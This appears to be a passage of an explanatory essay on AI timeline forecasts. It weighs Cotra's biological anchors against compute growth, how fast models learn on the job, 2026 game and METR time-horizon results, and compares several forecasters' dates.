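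Cotra had other reasons for choosing a factor of 1,000. Many networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Human inventions also tend to compare badly with their natural counterparts, typically taking 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. In the interview with Filan, she gave the examples of cameras, which are bulkier than eyes and see less detail, and solar panels, which capture more of the sun's energy than leaves but cost much more to produce.

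In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes replied that all this depends on using today's kind of network. If the brain's algorithm is as different as he supposes, we can learn little about it from how much data current networks need, and companies can't have tried it already, however much money they had.

Byrnes also thought that applying the factor of 1,000 counted some of the inefficiency twice. Running 10^15 operations per second on the chips he had in mind would take about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts, so the estimate already makes the computer 10,000 times less energy-efficient. Another factor of 1,000 would raise the power to 200 megawatts. He expected the true factor to be below 1, because engineers who understand an algorithm can run it directly without simulating the cells. For example, one line of code containing a sine function might replace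 30 nerve cells that produce a steady rhythm.

His replies work well for the case he describes, but Cotra was forecasting networks like those of 2020. For those, the double-counting objection covers only part of the factor, because a network that learns from a thousand times as many examples needs a thousand times as much computation, no matter how fairly we convert nerve cells into operations.

### Have developers already passed the lifetime anchor?

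Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 4 × 10^25 operations and didn't produce general AI. That is about 40 times the 10^24 operations estimated for a brain during a human upbringing. The computation of one upbringing therefore isn't enough for today's methods, though it might be enough for an algorithm that learns as people do.

Cotra expressed the full anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with actual training requires adjusting for better algorithms since then. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review, does this with newer data from Epoch AI. The number of operations in the largest runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each operation about three times as effective every year. Together, these increase *effective computation* 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow about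 3.6-fold a year, mainly because she put algorithmic progress at 30% a year instead of 200%. She had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition and had said it was the part she had researched least.

In 2020, the most advanced model, GPT-3, took about 10^23 operations. If we start from there and assume steady growth, developers reach the anchors in these years:

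| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates are too optimistic because neither rate can last. Cotra expected spending on one run to stop growing at about 1% of the largest economy's annual output, and chips to stop getting cheaper after a millionfold improvement, so her median was about 2050, later than most of the dates in the middle column.

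But the choice of anchor matters little when growth is fast, as the table shows. At the higher rate, going from short examples to ones that last days or years delays the forecast date by about five years. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. By 2022, Cotra had already brought her forecast forward to 2040.

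The lifetime anchor's date has passed, and the systems of 2025 fell short of general AI. That supports the low weight Cotra gave the anchor, but her range for the inefficiency factor was wide enough that one missed date doesn't rule the anchor out.

### How much delay would each claim add?

The same growth rates can be used to estimate what the four claims about childhood imply in years. If general AI needs more experience, it will be delayed until developers can afford the extra computation, assuming suitable data exist. A thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years at the higher growth rate and 5.4 years at the lower one.

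A need for elapsed time is different because more money doesn't shorten it. The delay is the length of a full training run multiplied by the number of full runs that must happen one after another. The table compares runs of 140 days, Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like algorithm, with upbringings of twenty years.

| Claim | If true, for example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Training needs 1,000 times as much computation | 3 to 5 years |
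| Elapsed time | Five full runs of 140 days | 1.9 years |
| Elapsed time | Five full runs of 20 years | 100 years |
| Order | Shuffled pretraining takes 1.8 times as much computation | 3 to 6 months |
| Order | Badly chosen reinforcement learning tasks take 6 times as much | 9 to 17 months |
| Early windows | One run of 140 days has to start again | Up to 140 days |

The figures for order use the largest savings that Zhang and colleagues found in their two studies, as if those savings applied to all of training. The figures leave out the time needed to find a good order.

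Five full training runs may be an overestimate. Byrnes expected one or two, plus many small tests, and believed that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once. Two runs of 140 days take about nine months. He guessed that turning a new algorithm into fast, reliable software would take three to six years, so in his scenario the engineering would take longer than the training.

Tests on small networks are quick today because small networks need less computation. They wouldn't save much time if learning took twenty years of real-time experience, because a small network would need just as long as a large one to get that experience.

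### The case for learning on the job

A more serious version of the argument is about new employees rather than children. To be useful, they have to learn a lot of information that nobody wrote down and that differs between offices, such as which customers need a phone call, why the team dropped a supplier, and whose approval really counts. Managers often say that new staff take six months to become useful.

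Dwarkesh Patel has made this case in the most detail. In a June 2025 essay, he described spending over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models for his podcast. He concluded that big companies had failed to rebuild their work around such models because it was hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models, not because the companies were stuffy.

Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), explains why more training in advance may not fix this. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a thousand copies of a model can attempt from the same starting point. Ordering something online is easy to check, but a thousand copies can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. He thinks this is one reason models learned to use websites more slowly than they learned to code. Developers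 can build imitation websites, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company. Such work provides few lessons, and they come once, after months or years. It's also hard to tell which decision caused the result, so a learner that needs many examples will learn very little from this kind of work.

Several well-known researchers hold related views. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that *continual learning*, or learning that continues after a model's release, is important. In their November 2025 interview, Sutskever compared the system he hopes to build to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and still has to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

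In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI can make only limited progress by imitating human data. They want systems to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on real-world signals such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They present this as the next stage of progress rather than a reason to expect a long wait. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that useful AI agents would take about a decade. He said models still lack some of the abilities they need, such as reliably remembering what they are told.

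None of them thinks a machine must spend twenty years growing up. Sutskever's teenager needs an apprenticeship, but many apprenticeships can run at once. If each of 1,000 occupations takes six months to learn, 1,000 copies can learn them all in six months, while one copy would need 500 years. The copies don't have to merge what they learn, because a developer could send the copy trained in accounting to every employer that needs an accountant. Each employer would then have to teach it the local details, but they could all do so at once. Most of the delay would come from inventing a machine that can learn this way at all.

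### Can anything replace the apprenticeship?

AI companies are betting on very broad training. A model that practises millions of checkable tasks may become so good at unfamiliar problems that it can pick up a new job within a single session. Patel regards whether this will work as an open question. As evidence against it, he cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse when they handle longer texts than they trained on, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

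Another possibility is to keep the whole six months in the model's *context*, the text it can refer to while it works. A worker who takes in 2,000 words an hour for 1,000 hours takes in 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. Patel calculates that a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights needs 320 kilobytes of working memory per token. The six months would therefore fill about 850 gigabytes, six times as much as the model's weights, which is expensive but possible. Video would be much harder, because 1,000 hours of it at a million tokens an hour would fill 320 terabytes.

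New designs can compress this memory, and a model could also keep written notes. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, write down what went wrong and hand the page to the next beginner. That seems right for skills, but much of what new employees learn is facts, such as where the files are and who approves expenses, and notes work well for those.

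A third option is to change the weights. One method, *on-policy self-distillation*, uses two versions of the same model, a teacher that can see everything that happened during a long session and a student that can't. Suppose that after a week at a firm, the teacher gives a 95% probability to sending a contract to the lawyers before the accountants, and the student gives it 50%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token it writes, and nobody has to score the result. But the student also learns any wrong lessons the teacher drew from the week.

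This kind of learning has worked in products only where a huge number of users teach the model the same thing. Cursor, a programming tool, uses over 400 million requests a day to teach a model which suggested edits people accept. Patel hasn't seen a model learn different things for different users, because one person's sessions don't supply enough data for ordinary gradient steps. He also suggests that a model could practise in a simulation it builds of its job, though he calls this much more speculative. He imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work with someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and then add the week's lessons to the weights that all its copies share. Some employers would object, since a law firm, for example, can't let its clients' secrets into a model that its rivals use.

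Others expect the problem to be easier. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence on continual learning, which pointed to a more hopeful conclusion than Patel's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less sceptical than Patel about many of the details.

### How well did models learn new games in 2026?

Games are one way to test whether a model can improve through practice without any change to its weights. In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that a model would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that this happened early. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra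 thinks is not far from how long a child would take.

Cotra argues that the fairest way to compare the two players is by how much computation each uses. By her estimates, the child's brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and a leading model perhaps 4 × 10^11 per token. In 50 hours, the child would use 1.8 × 10^20 operations, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens, or 2,500 every second. She concludes that Claude learned the game more efficiently than the child. But the internet has many Pokémon guides, so the model may have known a lot about the game before it started.

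A newer game is a better test of learning. Cotra gave a model only a 20% chance of matching a top player who had practiced Slay the Spire 2 for 50 hours, if the model hadn't trained on guides to the game. By August, models with software built specially for the game had won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one, though they may have had less practice than the human player would get.

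All of this learning took place within a session, without changing the weights. The loss of plasticity that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured comes from changing the weights, so it didn't arise here.

### What do METR's time horizons show?

METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. Cotra's training horizon is a different measure, which concerns how much experience each training example requires.

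According to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the software tasks they can complete, doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

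The exact values are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and for many long tasks it had estimated the human time rather than measured it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, but only four reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

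Even so, the record is strong evidence that models don't need training examples as long as the final task. These models spent most of their training predicting the next token, with feedback at every step, and they can now do some work that takes a skilled person a day or more, without first training on years of day-long assignments.

A model may not need to handle very long tasks to contribute to very long projects. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they can easily divide a month's work. If nearly every long project breaks into pieces of two weeks or less, a model that can handle 80 hours of work could contribute to a project of any length. She doubts that this will work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months.

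### Why software isn't enough to settle it

METR's tasks come with written instructions, and a program can usually check the result, so they measure something close to what reinforcement learning trains. They provide little evidence about whether a model can spend three months in an office and become better at its job.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how easily a task can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed half of the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. This covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the forecast drops to tasks that would take a person hours or days.

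Ordinary errands may be harder for AI than expert programming. By August 2026, Cotra still couldn't tell whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party by itself, although each part of the job looked easy. She was sure that none had organised a wedding for 100 guests. Organising a wedding takes less expertise than writing a compiler, but it involves months of messages to people who forget to reply, and a wrong booking may be impossible to undo. A shortage of robot data also holds back physical work. A model could therefore do years' worth of programming before it can do a few months of an event planner's job.

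### Which forecasts depend on how fast machines learn?

Forecasters often have different targets in mind, so their dates aren't directly comparable:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI around 2050 | Cost of computation |
| Crox's update of Davidson's model | General AI around 2030 | Cost of computation, with faster growth |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 | Progress in software |
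| Patel, 2025 | AI that learns on the job like a person by 2032 | Learning speed |
| Sutskever, 2025 | AI that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years | Learning method |
| Karpathy, 2025 | Useful agents in about a decade | Several missing abilities, including memory |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | Ten conditions, one of them learning speed |

Kokotajlo's forecast comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which defines an automated coder as one good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Three months earlier, his median had been late 2029. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are less certain but include more extreme outcomes. She gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all of AI research by the end of 2026, and thought it much more likely within three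 to five years. A summary of her January forecasts on Planned Obsolescence also gives a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts by the end of 2026.

Most of the early dates are for software and AI research, where work is relatively easy to check. Patel and Sutskever give later dates for a machine that learns as people do. Someone could accept both sets of dates, expecting automated programming in 2028 but no machine that can learn an arbitrary office job until several years later. Only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, of the forecasters in the table, count a human-length upbringing as a likely obstacle, and their forecast depends mostly on other things.

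If the software forecasts are right, the developments predicted in the other forecasts could arrive sooner, because automated researchers might discover better ways for machines to learn. They would write code and run small experiments much faster than people do. But to test whether a new method lets a machine improve over six months in a real office, they would have to wait six months. Five such trials, each building on the last, would take two and a half years.
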